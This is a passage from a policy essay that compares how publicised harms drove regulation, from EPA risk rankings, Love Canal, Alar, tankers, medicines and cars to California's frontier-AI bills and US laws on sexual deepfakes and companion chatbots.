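| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's compute cost, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

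Both bills protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers, but their fines differ. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $100 million on compute could have faced a fine of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a later one, if its model caused serious harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53, the maximum fine amounts to at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law classes as large.

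SB 53 had itself been stricter. An earlier version passed the Assembly committee by 10 votes to 0. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, later amendments narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Among other changes, they:

- removed public disclosure of risk assessments for models that companies use internally, and replaced it with confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services
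- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
- took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers
- removed contractors, such as outside safety testers, from the whistleblower protections
- limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm
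- prevented local governments from regulating frontier models themselves.

The change to incident reports matters especially for hidden layers. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer need not report the theft as a critical incident unless it leads to death or injury. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that the higher bar reduces the burden on companies but may leave governments with less information to prevent future harm. Officials would hear about many failures only after someone had been hurt, when the public might well know too.

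The final amendments were published less than a week before the committee's hearing on 11 September 2025. The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Some amendments added duties, including a yearly review of each large developer's safety framework.

### Why publicity did not save the first bill

SB 1047 was a prominent bill that much of the industry opposed, and it failed. This is compatible with Culpepper's claim that business loses influence as salience rises, because business can lose influence and still win some public fights. It is also uncertain how many voters cared about the bill. Culpepper's mechanism depends on the public caring, and actors and technology executives can fill the news without many voters caring about the result.

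Newsom gave other reasons for his veto. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, which is an argument for regulating how AI is used. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

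Newsom's objection about large models fits poorly with SB 53, which he signed a year later. That law has the same compute threshold, adds a revenue threshold and makes no distinction between high-risk and ordinary uses. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that the law does not cover the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which US government tests found far easier to hijack than similar American ones. Newsom may still have meant what he said, because a mistake about scope does less harm in a law that mainly requires disclosure. His demand for evidence fits his later actions better, since he commissioned a report and SB 53 drew on it.

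Flaws in SB 1047's design could also explain its veto. Singer, who was a lead writer of that report, and Phillips-Robins say critics objected to the bill's new liability for harms, its shutdown requirement and its checks on cloud customers. SB 53 contains none of these. But they were also among the provisions that companies had most reason to dislike, so we cannot tell from their removal whether they were badly designed or just unwelcome to companies.

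The evidence that business influenced the 2025 amendments is much stronger than the evidence that it influenced the veto. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than 50 supporters of SB 53, including labour unions, child-safety groups and the AI company Anthropic. Nine trade and business groups opposed the bill or asked for changes, and the late amendments mostly brought it closer to their position. Among these changes, the removal of the audits is the strongest evidence of business influence, because the governor's own experts had emphasised independent evaluation.

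The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations did not get everything they wanted. They asked for companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations, and for the law to cover risky models from small developers. They also objected to making companies send summaries on internal use to the state every three months. The legislature kept the summaries, although a company can propose another reasonable schedule.

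Gormley's scheme fits this sequence better than salience alone. When the first bill became prominent, a politician made the decision, then turned to experts for the next step because the subject was complex. Trade groups then got many of the details they wanted in a second bill, which caused much less public argument. Expert influence may also help explain why a law covered internal deployment without public pressure. The working group had written that oversight was critical for "internal testing and safety controls" as well as for external outputs, and the committee quoted this to support the duty to report on internal use.

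Those reports might help criminals or foreign governments, so there is a reasonable case for keeping them confidential. But outsiders then cannot check whether officials respond to them.

Regulators have sometimes grown closer to the industries they oversee when few outsiders were watching. *Contemporary Regulatory Policy* (Eisner, Worsham and Ringquist, 2006) describes how this happened at the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railroads. Farmers had influenced its decisions on freight rates. When they lost political power and railroad regulation drew less public attention, the commission turned to the railroads for support, and a 1920 law directed it to set minimum rates that would guarantee the industry's profits.

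Eisner and colleagues doubt that this sort of capture threatens modern safety and environmental agencies, which cover the whole economy and face advocacy groups that can intervene or go to court. California's Office of Emergency Services should be somewhat protected because it deals with far more than AI. But advocacy groups would struggle to challenge how the office handles reports they aren't allowed to read.

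## Earlier cases of regulation driven by attention

AI law is too young to show the effects of decades of attention-driven regulation, but environmental law is old enough. In 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began checking whether its priorities matched the risks it was supposed to reduce. The results, published in *Unfinished Business* (1987), make it possible to compare public concern, official effort and estimated harm across the whole field.

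### Waste sites and radon

When EPA opened in 1970, the worst environmental problems were obvious. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987) lists soot and smoke from cars and smokestacks, raw sewage, and chemicals in wastewater. By the mid-1980s the agency also faced slower and less visible problems, such as climate change and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses. Congress gave EPA detailed orders and deadlines for particular kinds of pollution, and the agency rarely asked which kinds did the most harm.

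Morgenstern directed the study, in which about 75 managers and experts from all of EPA's programmes worked for nine months in four groups. The groups covered cancer, other health effects, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility and damaged materials. They divided the field into 31 problems that roughly matched EPA's existing programmes. Each group ranked the problems for its own type of risk, and nobody tried to combine the four rankings. The groups considered only the risk that remained under existing controls, and left out the cost of reducing it, EPA's legal powers, and whether people had accepted it voluntarily.

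The cancer group's results include these:

| Problem | Cancer rank | Estimated cases a year | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor radon | 1 (tied) | 5,000 to 20,000 | Exposure in homes; some cases due to radon and smoking together |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | 1 (tied) | About 250 | Four substances out of more than 20,000 |
| Pesticide residues on food | 3 | About 6,000 | Seven pesticides, extrapolated to 200 |
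| Inactive hazardous waste sites | 8 | Just over 1,000 | Six chemicals at 35 sites, extrapolated to about 25,000 sites |
| Active hazardous waste sites | 13 | Probably under 100 | No national estimate |

The ranks depended heavily on judgement. Inactive waste sites had four times as many estimated cases as workplace chemicals but ranked seven places lower, because the group assumed that the thousands of workplace substances it had not assessed would add many more cases. The group also ranked problems by the total number of expected cancers. Waste sites that expose only a few families count for little on that measure, even though EPA noted that individual risks near them could be very high.

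EPA staff judged that the agency was making little effort on several large risks, including radon, other indoor air pollution, climate change and pesticides. It was making a great effort on waste sites and underground storage tanks, which they ranked as medium or low risks. Leslie Roberts reported in *Science* in 1990 that the agency had spent several billion dollars on waste cleanup in 1987, and several million on indoor air pollution and climate change.

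Opinion polls matched the spending better than the experts' risk estimates did. People were most worried about chemical waste, water pollution, accidents at chemical plants and air pollution, and least worried about indoor air, consumer products and global warming. Morgenstern concluded that EPA's priorities were "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks". The public and the experts both ranked outdoor air pollution high, however.

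Morgenstern warned that a mismatch between effort and risk was not necessarily a mistake. Some risks, such as industrial pollution of rivers, might be low because the government had worked hard on them, and could rise again if it stopped. He did not think this explained the low ranking of waste sites, where the risk appeared low even without a long history of effort.

Radon's neglect also has an explanation unrelated to attention. Nobody emits radon, so EPA had no polluter to regulate. It also lacked clear legal authority over indoor air, and the government relied mainly on warning homeowners. Such warnings cost far less than digging up a waste dump, so the gap in spending exaggerates the gap in effort. Morgenstern suspected that extra money would do more good on the neglected problems, but his staff had not analysed the cost of reducing each risk.

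### The 1990 review

William Reilly, who took charge of EPA in 1989, asked its Science Advisory Board, a group of outside experts, to review the study. A committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers carried out the review, and the board's report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), praised the attempt but criticised the method. The study's list of 31 problems mixed pollutants, sources of pollution and groups of exposed people, which made comparisons "tenuous at best". It also omitted the loss of natural habitats, because staff had based the list on EPA's existing laws and programmes. Experts can therefore repeat the gaps in earlier laws even when they are trying to correct them.

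The committee's health specialists declined to rank the risks, but named four for which the evidence of high risk was strongest: outdoor air pollution, workers' exposure to chemicals, indoor pollution including radon, and contaminated drinking water. Its ecologists put habitat loss, species extinction, ozone depletion and climate change at the top of their ranking, and oil spills and groundwater pollution near the bottom. The committee agreed with EPA's staff that environmental laws reflected public perceptions of risk more than scientific understanding.

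It also described a pattern within each problem that resembles the one proposed for AI. Congress had usually acted when harm was readily apparent, as with city smog or falling numbers of bald eagles. The resulting rules mostly required "end-of-pipe" controls, which catch pollutants at the smokestack, tailpipe or sewer outfall. The committee wanted more effort to change production so that it created less waste. But inspectors can also take samples most easily at the end of a pipe, so ease of enforcement explains this pattern about as well as attention does.

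Reilly had little room to act on the advice. Roberts reported that existing laws, salaries and rent took up about 80% of EPA's budget and that Congress had effectively settled another 15%, leaving 5% that the agency could shift between programmes. Spending on radon and climate change was already rising. But EPA projected that yearly costs related to Superfund, the programme for cleaning up abandoned waste sites, would rise from $683 million in 1987 to more than $8 billion by 2000, according to *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

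Attempts to make risk ranking permanent had mixed results. In 1991, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan introduced a bill that would have required EPA to seek expert rankings and use them to manage its resources, but Congress did not enact it. According to Clarke's *Comparative Risk*, Washington State went furthest. It ranked 23 threats, passed several new environmental laws and moved $6.8 million towards higher risks. In 1993, a new head reorganised the state's environment department and disbanded the planning staff behind the project.

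### Love Canal

The polls and budgets of 1987 cannot show whether attention drove spending or the other way round, because a government that spends billions cleaning up waste gives people a reason to fear the waste. The order of events is clearer in the history of Superfund.

Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste into Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. It covered the waste with earth and sold the land to the school board for $1. The area became a neighbourhood of more than 200 houses, with a school and playground on the old canal. In 1976, after several unusually wet years, the canal overflowed, and the local press began to report residents' fears about burned children, undrinkable water and black sludge.

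Kuran and Sunstein use the events that followed as their main example of an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a belief seem more plausible. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, read the newspaper stories in June 1978 and went door to door organising protests. By August, New York's health commissioner and President Jimmy Carter had declared emergencies, and the state had agreed to move 239 families.

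In 1980 the press obtained a study reporting chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, before EPA had arranged a scientific review. The *New York Times* put it on the front page, although other scientists later rejected the study as flawed. Residents then held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families.

In polls that year, 80% of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites. Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years, and by 1994 Congress had committed $13.6 billion. Public attention clearly came before the money, but the idea for a law was older, because EPA had started drafting one on abandoned waste before the publicity of 1978.

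The waste at Love Canal was buried for more than two decades before it came to dominate public concern, which supports the view that people notice hidden systems when they break down. The hidden layers of AI could become prominent in the same way if a failure in one of them reached people's homes.

Kuran and Sunstein consider Superfund a costly mistake. They cite follow-up studies that found no abnormal health trends among Love Canal residents, and point out that tobacco killed about 400,000 Americans a year while the government did much less about it. Later research is less reassuring. In *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (2008), Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues followed 6,181 former residents and identified 725 deaths between 1979 and 1996. They could not show that the overall death rate differed from that of the state or the county.

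*Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) found 304 cancers and elevated rates of some types. The Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, had reported that New York State's preliminary findings, based on small numbers, showed high rates of birth defects and of bladder and kidney cancers. Gibbs objected that officials had examined only health problems that state databases tracked. *Love Canal, Three Decades Later*, in the magazine Reason, concludes from the same state research that residents were not especially prone to early death, cancer or birth defects.

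The numbers are too small to rule out either reading. The state and federal governments had also moved many of these people away by 1980, so we cannot tell from their later health what would have happened if they had stayed. Evidence from other sites suggests that cleanup helps. Janet Currie and colleagues (2011) examined births near Superfund sites in five states and found that cleanup reduced birth defects by roughly 20% to 25% among babies living within two kilometres. The case that the public overreacted to waste is therefore weaker than it looked in 1999, although Currie's result is not enough to justify spending so much more on waste than on radon.

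The psychologist Paul Slovic objects for a different reason to the idea that the public was wrong. In *Perception of Risk* (1987) he reported that experts' judgements of risk closely follow expected deaths, while other people also consider dread, lack of control and the chance of a catastrophe. At Love Canal, a company had buried poison and a school board had let people live beside it, a risk the families who moved in had not agreed to. Radon, by contrast, is natural, and householders can test for it.

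Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, add that risk regulation endorses some cultural outlooks over others, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. They want rational procedures that also respect different worldviews. The Science Advisory Board had accepted part of this argument in 1990, writing that public perceptions include values such as justice and that science should not be the only basis for policy.

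EPA's staff deliberately left consent and fairness out of their rankings, so the rankings cannot prove that the public had the wrong priorities. They are stronger evidence that public concern predicts where governments put their effort. The same caution applies to AI outputs, because a count of deaths or financial losses would mostly miss the harm done by a sexual deepfake.

### Alar

Slovic's defence is harder to apply to Alar, a chemical that kept apples on the tree longer and improved their appearance. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, used early results from animal tests to estimate that Alar would cause cancer in 4,700 to 6,200 preschool children, or about one in 4,200 of those exposed. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of an apple marked with a skull and crossbones. The group had planned for people to hear the message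 repeatedly from many outlets within a short time.

EPA reviewed the evidence and estimated the risk at one in 111,000, which it later revised to one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the campaigners' figure. By the time it announced the first estimate, schools had stopped serving apples and shops had removed them. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and the federal government set aside $15 million to buy surplus fruit. Alar's manufacturer stopped selling it in the United States that year, although EPA had not completed a ban.

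Kuran and Sunstein see this as a scare over a minor or doubtful hazard, though they note that two public health specialists, David Rall and Philip Landrigan, maintained in 1998 that the science behind it was solid. Experiments in Sunstein and Zeckhauser's *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011) suggest one reason why EPA's lower numbers calmed so few people. Given a vivid description of cancer from arsenic in drinking water, participants would pay no more to remove a risk that was ten times larger. If fear works this way outside the laboratory, correcting a figure from one in 4,200 to one in 111,000 will do little to reduce it.

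But the campaigners had chosen a subject that EPA's experts thought the agency neglected. *Unfinished Business* ranked pesticide residues on food third for cancer risk, far above waste sites. The public was probably wrong about the danger of one chemical but closer to expert opinion about pesticide residues in general. Attention to a vivid AI failure could likewise exaggerate that failure while pointing to a real weakness behind it.

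### Tankers and runoff

In March 1989, a month after the *60 Minutes* broadcast, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability bills since the 1970s. In August 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which raised companies' liability, expanded a cleanup fund and began a 25-year phase-in of double hulls for tankers in American waters.

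Much more oil reaches the sea without an accident. In *Oil in the Sea III* (2003), the US National Research Council estimated that tanker spills put an average of 5,300 tonnes a year into North American waters during the 1990s. Rivers and runoff from land carried about 54,000 tonnes a year, including oil that had leaked from cars and washed off roads. Runoff never produced an event like the Alaskan spill, and Congress passed nothing comparable to the double-hull rule to deal with it.

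The comparison is imperfect because the 1990s average leaves out the *Exxon Valdez*, which spilled about seven years' worth of oil at that average rate in one place. A large spill in one bay can do damage that the same amount spread along a continent's coast would not. Tanker spills may also have been low in the 1990s partly because the new law worked, and EPA staff made the same argument about river pollution. A rule on runoff would also have to cover millions of cars and car parks, whereas a port inspector can look at a ship's hull.

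The tanker law also suggests that public attention can lead to rules on more than visible harm. The double-hull requirement governs the ship's design rather than the cleanup of spills, and it was adopted because the public had seen what happened when a single hull tore open.

### Medicines

American medicine law shifted its focus from labels to laboratory testing in two steps, each after a disaster. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 dealt mostly with contaminated products and false labels, and did not require anyone to test a medicine before selling it.

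In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and had checked the mixture's flavour and appearance but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent most of its field staff to track down the remaining bottles. The agency could legally seize them only because the label said "elixir", which implied that the product contained alcohol when it did not.

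Supporters of a stronger law had first brought a bill to Congress in 1933, but it stalled. After the deaths, officials asked for control over new drugs before sale, which the original bill had not included. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within a set period, the company could start selling.

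The 1962 US drug law began with a campaign about prices. From 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on the drug industry's profits, and his bill would also have made companies prove that their products worked. By June 1962 a Senate committee had greatly weakened it. The following month, the *Washington Post* reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market. The sedative had caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress restored much of the bill and passed it unanimously that October.

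Thalidomide worked well enough as a sedative but was unsafe. Yet the main new requirement in the 1962 law was proof of effectiveness, because Kefauver's bill already contained it. The law left out his proposed limits on drug patents, which were closer to his original purpose. This is a clear example of Kingdon's point that advocates attach a ready proposal to whatever problem is drawing attention, even if the proposal does not fit the problem closely.

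Both laws regulated work the public never saw. After 1962 companies needed FDA approval, and the agency could examine how they ran trials on patients. Industry resistance had held back the earlier bills until publicity overcame it, as Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict.

### Cars

Road deaths were a steady harm rather than a sudden one. By the mid-1960s, crashes killed close to 50,000 Americans a year, and most public discussion blamed drivers. Meanwhile, researchers had found that many injuries came from a "second collision", when a person's body hit the steering column, dashboard or windscreen. A car that spread and absorbed the force of that impact could save people no matter what had caused the crash.

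Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, took this argument to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologised at a televised Senate hearing. The scandal over the company's conduct helped turn a familiar statistic into a political issue. No single crash had brought the subject to national attention. That September President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let federal officials set safety standards for the design of new cars.

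The new agency issued its first 20 standards within months, drawing largely on the government's existing rules for buying its own vehicles and on the industry's engineering standards. Progress then slowed. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst describe how the regulator, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, turned from design standards to recalls during the 1970s.

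Courts were one reason for the change. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back a rule on airbags and other automatic protection because the agency had not specified its crash-test dummy objectively enough. In 1978 another court blocked much of a standard for truck brakes. Judges were more willing to uphold recalls, which required the agency to show only that a particular vehicle had a defect. Congress strengthened recalls in 1974 by requiring companies to repair defects for free.

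Public anger also played a part. A 1970s rule led carmakers to fit devices that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated them, and Congress used the same 1974 law to ban the agency from requiring them. Drivers noticed the inconvenience on every trip but could not see the deaths the devices prevented.

Mashaw and Harfst doubt that recalls did much for safety, since mechanical defects cause only a small share of crashes. A recall responds to a fault that has already appeared, whereas a design standard applies to every new car. Their history suggests that even after a law addresses a hidden cause, the regulator can return to visible failures once public interest fades and each new standard has to withstand legal challenges. The shift was only partial, because the early standards stayed in force and airbags became compulsory in the 1990s.

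### What moved the rules upstream

The table compares the six cases by whether a proposal existed beforehand, how well officials could measure the cause, and what the new rules covered.

| Case | Existing proposal | Could officials measure the cause? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, 1938 | Stalled bill from 1933 | Yes, by testing for toxicity | Evidence of safety before sale |
| Medicines, 1962 | Kefauver's bill | Yes, by clinical trials | Proof of effectiveness and approval before sale |
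| Cars, 1966 | Standards for government vehicles | Yes, by crash tests | Design standards, later mostly recalls |
| Waste sites, 1980 | EPA's draft law | Chemicals, yes; illness, poorly | Cleanup of existing sites |
| Alar, 1989 | EPA review already under way | Disputed sixtyfold | Manufacturer withdrew the product |
| Tankers, 1990 | Spill bills from the 1970s | Yes, by inspecting the hull | Double hulls |

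A prepared proposal seems almost necessary for a law to pass, since somebody had already done much of the drafting or technical work before Congress passed each of the five laws. Having a proposal doesn't explain how far upstream a law reached, because Superfund, which dealt mainly with cleanup, had a draft too. The proposal also need not contain the eventual rule. Safety testing was added to the 1938 bill only after people had died, although officials already had a bill to add it to.

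Whether the harm could be measured distinguishes the cases better. Anyone could give diethylene glycol to an animal and see whether it died, and engineers could crash a car with a dummy inside. At Love Canal, scientists could find chemicals in the soil but argued for 30 years over whether these had made people ill. A rule that makes a company test something before sale needs a test that officials, companies and courts will accept. The 1972 airbag decision shows that a rule can fail this requirement even when the cause of harm is fairly well understood, if the agency has not defined its test instrument precisely.

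It also helped that a company controlled the cause. Massengill could have tested its solvent, and carmakers could redesign a steering column, whereas nobody makes radon or is specifically responsible for oil on the roads. The hidden layers of AI look more like medicines and cars in this respect, since an identifiable company usually chooses the training data, runs the model in-house or sets an agent's permissions. Some of these layers are easier to measure than others. Officials can express compute as a number of operations, but they have no equally simple measure of whether a company is using a model safely in-house.

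Agency capability mattered in different ways in these cases. The FDA already had chemists and inspectors in 1937, but Kelsey could hold back thalidomide only because the 1938 law let the FDA review new drugs. The car regulator was new in 1966, but it could borrow standards from elsewhere. The EPA had plenty of technical staff in the 1980s but could not reallocate most of its budget. Expertise is therefore of limited use if the legislature has already decided how an agency must spend its money.

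Six cases cannot establish a rule, especially since all of them are well known because something happened afterwards. A proper test would include disasters that led to no law, and check whether they lacked a proposal, a measurement or an agency. The dates also show that upstream regulation does not necessarily follow quickly. Congress took 56 years and two disasters to move from requiring honest labels on medicines to requiring proof that they worked.

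The cases suggest that attention influences which problem lawmakers take up more than how deeply they regulate it. The Alaskan spill led to rules on how tankers are built but did little about runoff. Similarly, a scandal over faked videos might lead lawmakers to regulate how companies train and build video generators, which is a hidden layer, but not to examine the models that companies use only in-house.

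## What publicised harms have added to AI law

Two recent American legal responses test whether attention to a visible AI harm leads lawmakers to address its cause. One concerns sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people, and the other concerns companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Journalists covered both harms heavily, so we can trace each from the first reports to a bill and then to a law.

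### Sexual deepfakes

People began posting sexual deepfakes of actresses online in 2017. In 2019 Virginia became one of the first states to act, by extending its law against sharing nude pictures without consent to cover fake images. The change took only a few words because the statute already defined the offence and the penalty.

Sexual deepfakes became national news in October 2023, after students in Westfield, New Jersey, and Aledo, Texas, made fake nude pictures of girls at their schools. Two of the girls, Francesca Mani and Elliston Berry, both 14, spoke publicly. Three months later, sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew tens of millions of views before the company removed it.

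Within a week of the Swift images, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. In June 2024 Ted Cruz, a senator from Berry's home state, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April 2025, and President Donald Trump signed it the next month.

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish real or AI-made intimate images of people without their consent. Platforms must also remove such an image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026), the federal consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026. Penalties can reach $53,088 per offence, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. The duty applies to services that mainly host user material, as IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* explains. It places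 no requirements on how a company trains an image generator.

Public attention only partly explains why Congress chose this rule. Berry's family had spent months trying to get Snapchat to delete the pictures, so a deadline for removal dealt directly with their complaint. The rule was also easy to draft. Almost every state already punished people for sharing real intimate images, and a 2022 federal law let victims sue over them. Copyright law had used a similar system of requests and removals since 1998. Congress had no comparable model for a rule on training, and would have had to decide which data make a generator capable of producing nudes.

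Supporters could also expect credit. The First Lady, Melania Trump, campaigned for the act, and the FTC's chairman thanked her by name when enforcement began. NCOSE, a group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, mentions in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* that its staff were personally invited to the signing at the White House, a kind of ceremony few politicians could hold for a rule on training data.

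The timing suggests that publicity mattered, since sexual deepfakes had existed for six years before those of schoolgirls and a famous singer drew Congress's attention. But Congress may simply have been responding to growing harm, since cheap and easy tools spread in 2023 and put many more people at risk.

Events in 2026 show that publicity is not always enough to produce a law. In January, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, caused an uproar by producing thousands of sexualised images of real people on X. The US Senate responded by unanimously passing the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026). The bill would set damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

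The Senate had already passed an earlier version in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. The new version also stalled in the House. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) covers a campaign visit on 17 November, and Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), which tracks members' positions, still showed no House vote in early December. This delay fits better with the argument that slow institutions hold up laws even when lawmakers know about a problem. Inattention is a poor explanation, because the bill had a celebrity advocate and two major scandals behind it.

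A related bill, the NO FAKES Act, would protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised digital copies. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced it on 18 June, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026).

The Grok scandal also drew attention to the tool that made the images, because the companies that generated and hosted them were sister companies. In 2026 Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, software that makes a clothed person appear nude. The bill dated from 2025, before the scandal. In July, xAI sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), a technology writer who thinks people should shun such apps, argues that the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

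Federal officials have focused on the images that the same tools produce. In May 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify services, reminding them to give people a way to request the removal of images. Minnesota's ban therefore applies at an earlier stage than the federal act. But it still regulates what a product can do, and a company could comply by blocking certain requests without changing its training data.

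### Companion chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and the case made national news. In January 2025 the California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, and Garcia campaigned for it.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged and helped him. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 in October, a year after Garcia's lawsuit. The Raine case added pressure shortly before the bill became law, but Padilla had written the bill before Adam died.

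Under SB 243, a company must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must have a procedure for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also take measures to prevent sexual content and remind the user every three hours to take a break. New York had passed a shorter law in May 2025, as part of its budget, requiring notices and a self-harm procedure.

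No existing crime covered a chatbot's conversation with a child, so legislators could not extend one as Virginia had done. They instead borrowed from warning labels and suicide-prevention services. A notice requirement is also far easier to enforce than a ban on training a chatbot to keep lonely people talking.

In 2025 California passed SB 243, which regulated chatbot outputs, but stricter rules on design and capability failed. An earlier version of the bill restricted rewards that chatbots give at unpredictable intervals to keep people engaged, but the legislature removed that restriction. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have stopped companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain kinds of harm. He objected that it might amount to a complete ban for minors.

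Other states soon followed, and 12 had such laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All 12 require a notice that the user is talking to AI, and procedures for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring people to help. Ten have stricter rules for minors, which generally require reasonable measures against sexual content and emotional manipulation. These rules also tend to cover points or rewards that maximise engagement, an idea that California dropped in 2025 but that became common elsewhere within a year.

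Unlike the other laws, Connecticut's forbids companies to offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot is capable of specified harmful interactions. This test is close to the one in the bill Newsom vetoed. A company could break this rule before any child has received a harmful message, so it would need to test the model in advance.

California went further on 10 September 2026, when Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety. One of them, named after Adam Raine, limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Operators must also have safety plans. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Raine's mother at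 an event for the new laws that day, sitting between two members of the state Assembly and holding up his photograph.

OpenAI supported the law, even though it could make the company liable for failing to act. A large developer may prefer a single set of known duties, or expect to lose a public fight with bereaved parents. The industry resisted this law less than it resisted SB 1047.

On 28 October New York banned a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The banned features include messages that use flattery, encourage secrecy or suggest that the chatbot is a real person with emotions. The attorney general can sue, and a court could order a company to shut down the chatbot or destroy data.

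The same report covers new California duties for companies to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show what they did about those risks and submit to an independent audit. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, sees New York's law as part of a shift from requiring notices and crisis procedures to regulating how chatbots are designed and operated.

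This shift partly contradicts the idea that attention to outputs leaves the rest of the system unregulated. Most of New York's banned features are still kinds of message that a parent could recognise in a chat log. The California audit goes deeper, because an auditor checking whether a company reduced a risk will probably need its internal tests. States moved from notices to audits in about a year, far faster than American medicine law moved beyond labels.

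Some legislators have sought to regulate how AI is trained. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents start-ups, describes a state measure that treated core decisions about training a chatbot as a felony. In the same session, the legislature passed another measure that only commissioned a study of chatbot regulation.

Publicity seems to have done more to get chatbot bills introduced than to get them passed. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and had enacted 14 by 1 July. At most 14% had therefore become law, compared with a normal rate of fewer than 15% for state bills in general.

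Federal policy may also have favoured chatbot laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against burdensome state AI laws, but it listed child safety among the subjects that the federal government should leave to the states. Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, thinks this probably influenced what states passed, although child safety would have attracted legislators anyway. The order also exempted data centre infrastructure, on which states had enacted 28 laws by 1 July. Legislators who wanted to avoid a federal fight therefore had a reason to regulate chatbots that was unrelated to how visible chatbots are.

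### Counting the laws

These two subjects show that publicised harms can lead to laws. To find out whether such laws dominate, we also need to count the others. MultiState, a company that tracks bills for clients, sorts the 144 state AI laws of 2025 by what they require in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

| Type of law | Number enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on deepfakes | 67 |
| Duties on private companies that develop or use AI | 28 |
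| Duties only on government's own use of AI | 22 |
| No duties, such as laws creating study groups | 27 |

The four groups add up to 144, so MultiState seems to have counted each law once. Almost half of the laws concern deepfakes, both sexual and election-related. The true share is slightly higher because two laws on sexual deepfakes appear among the duties on private companies.

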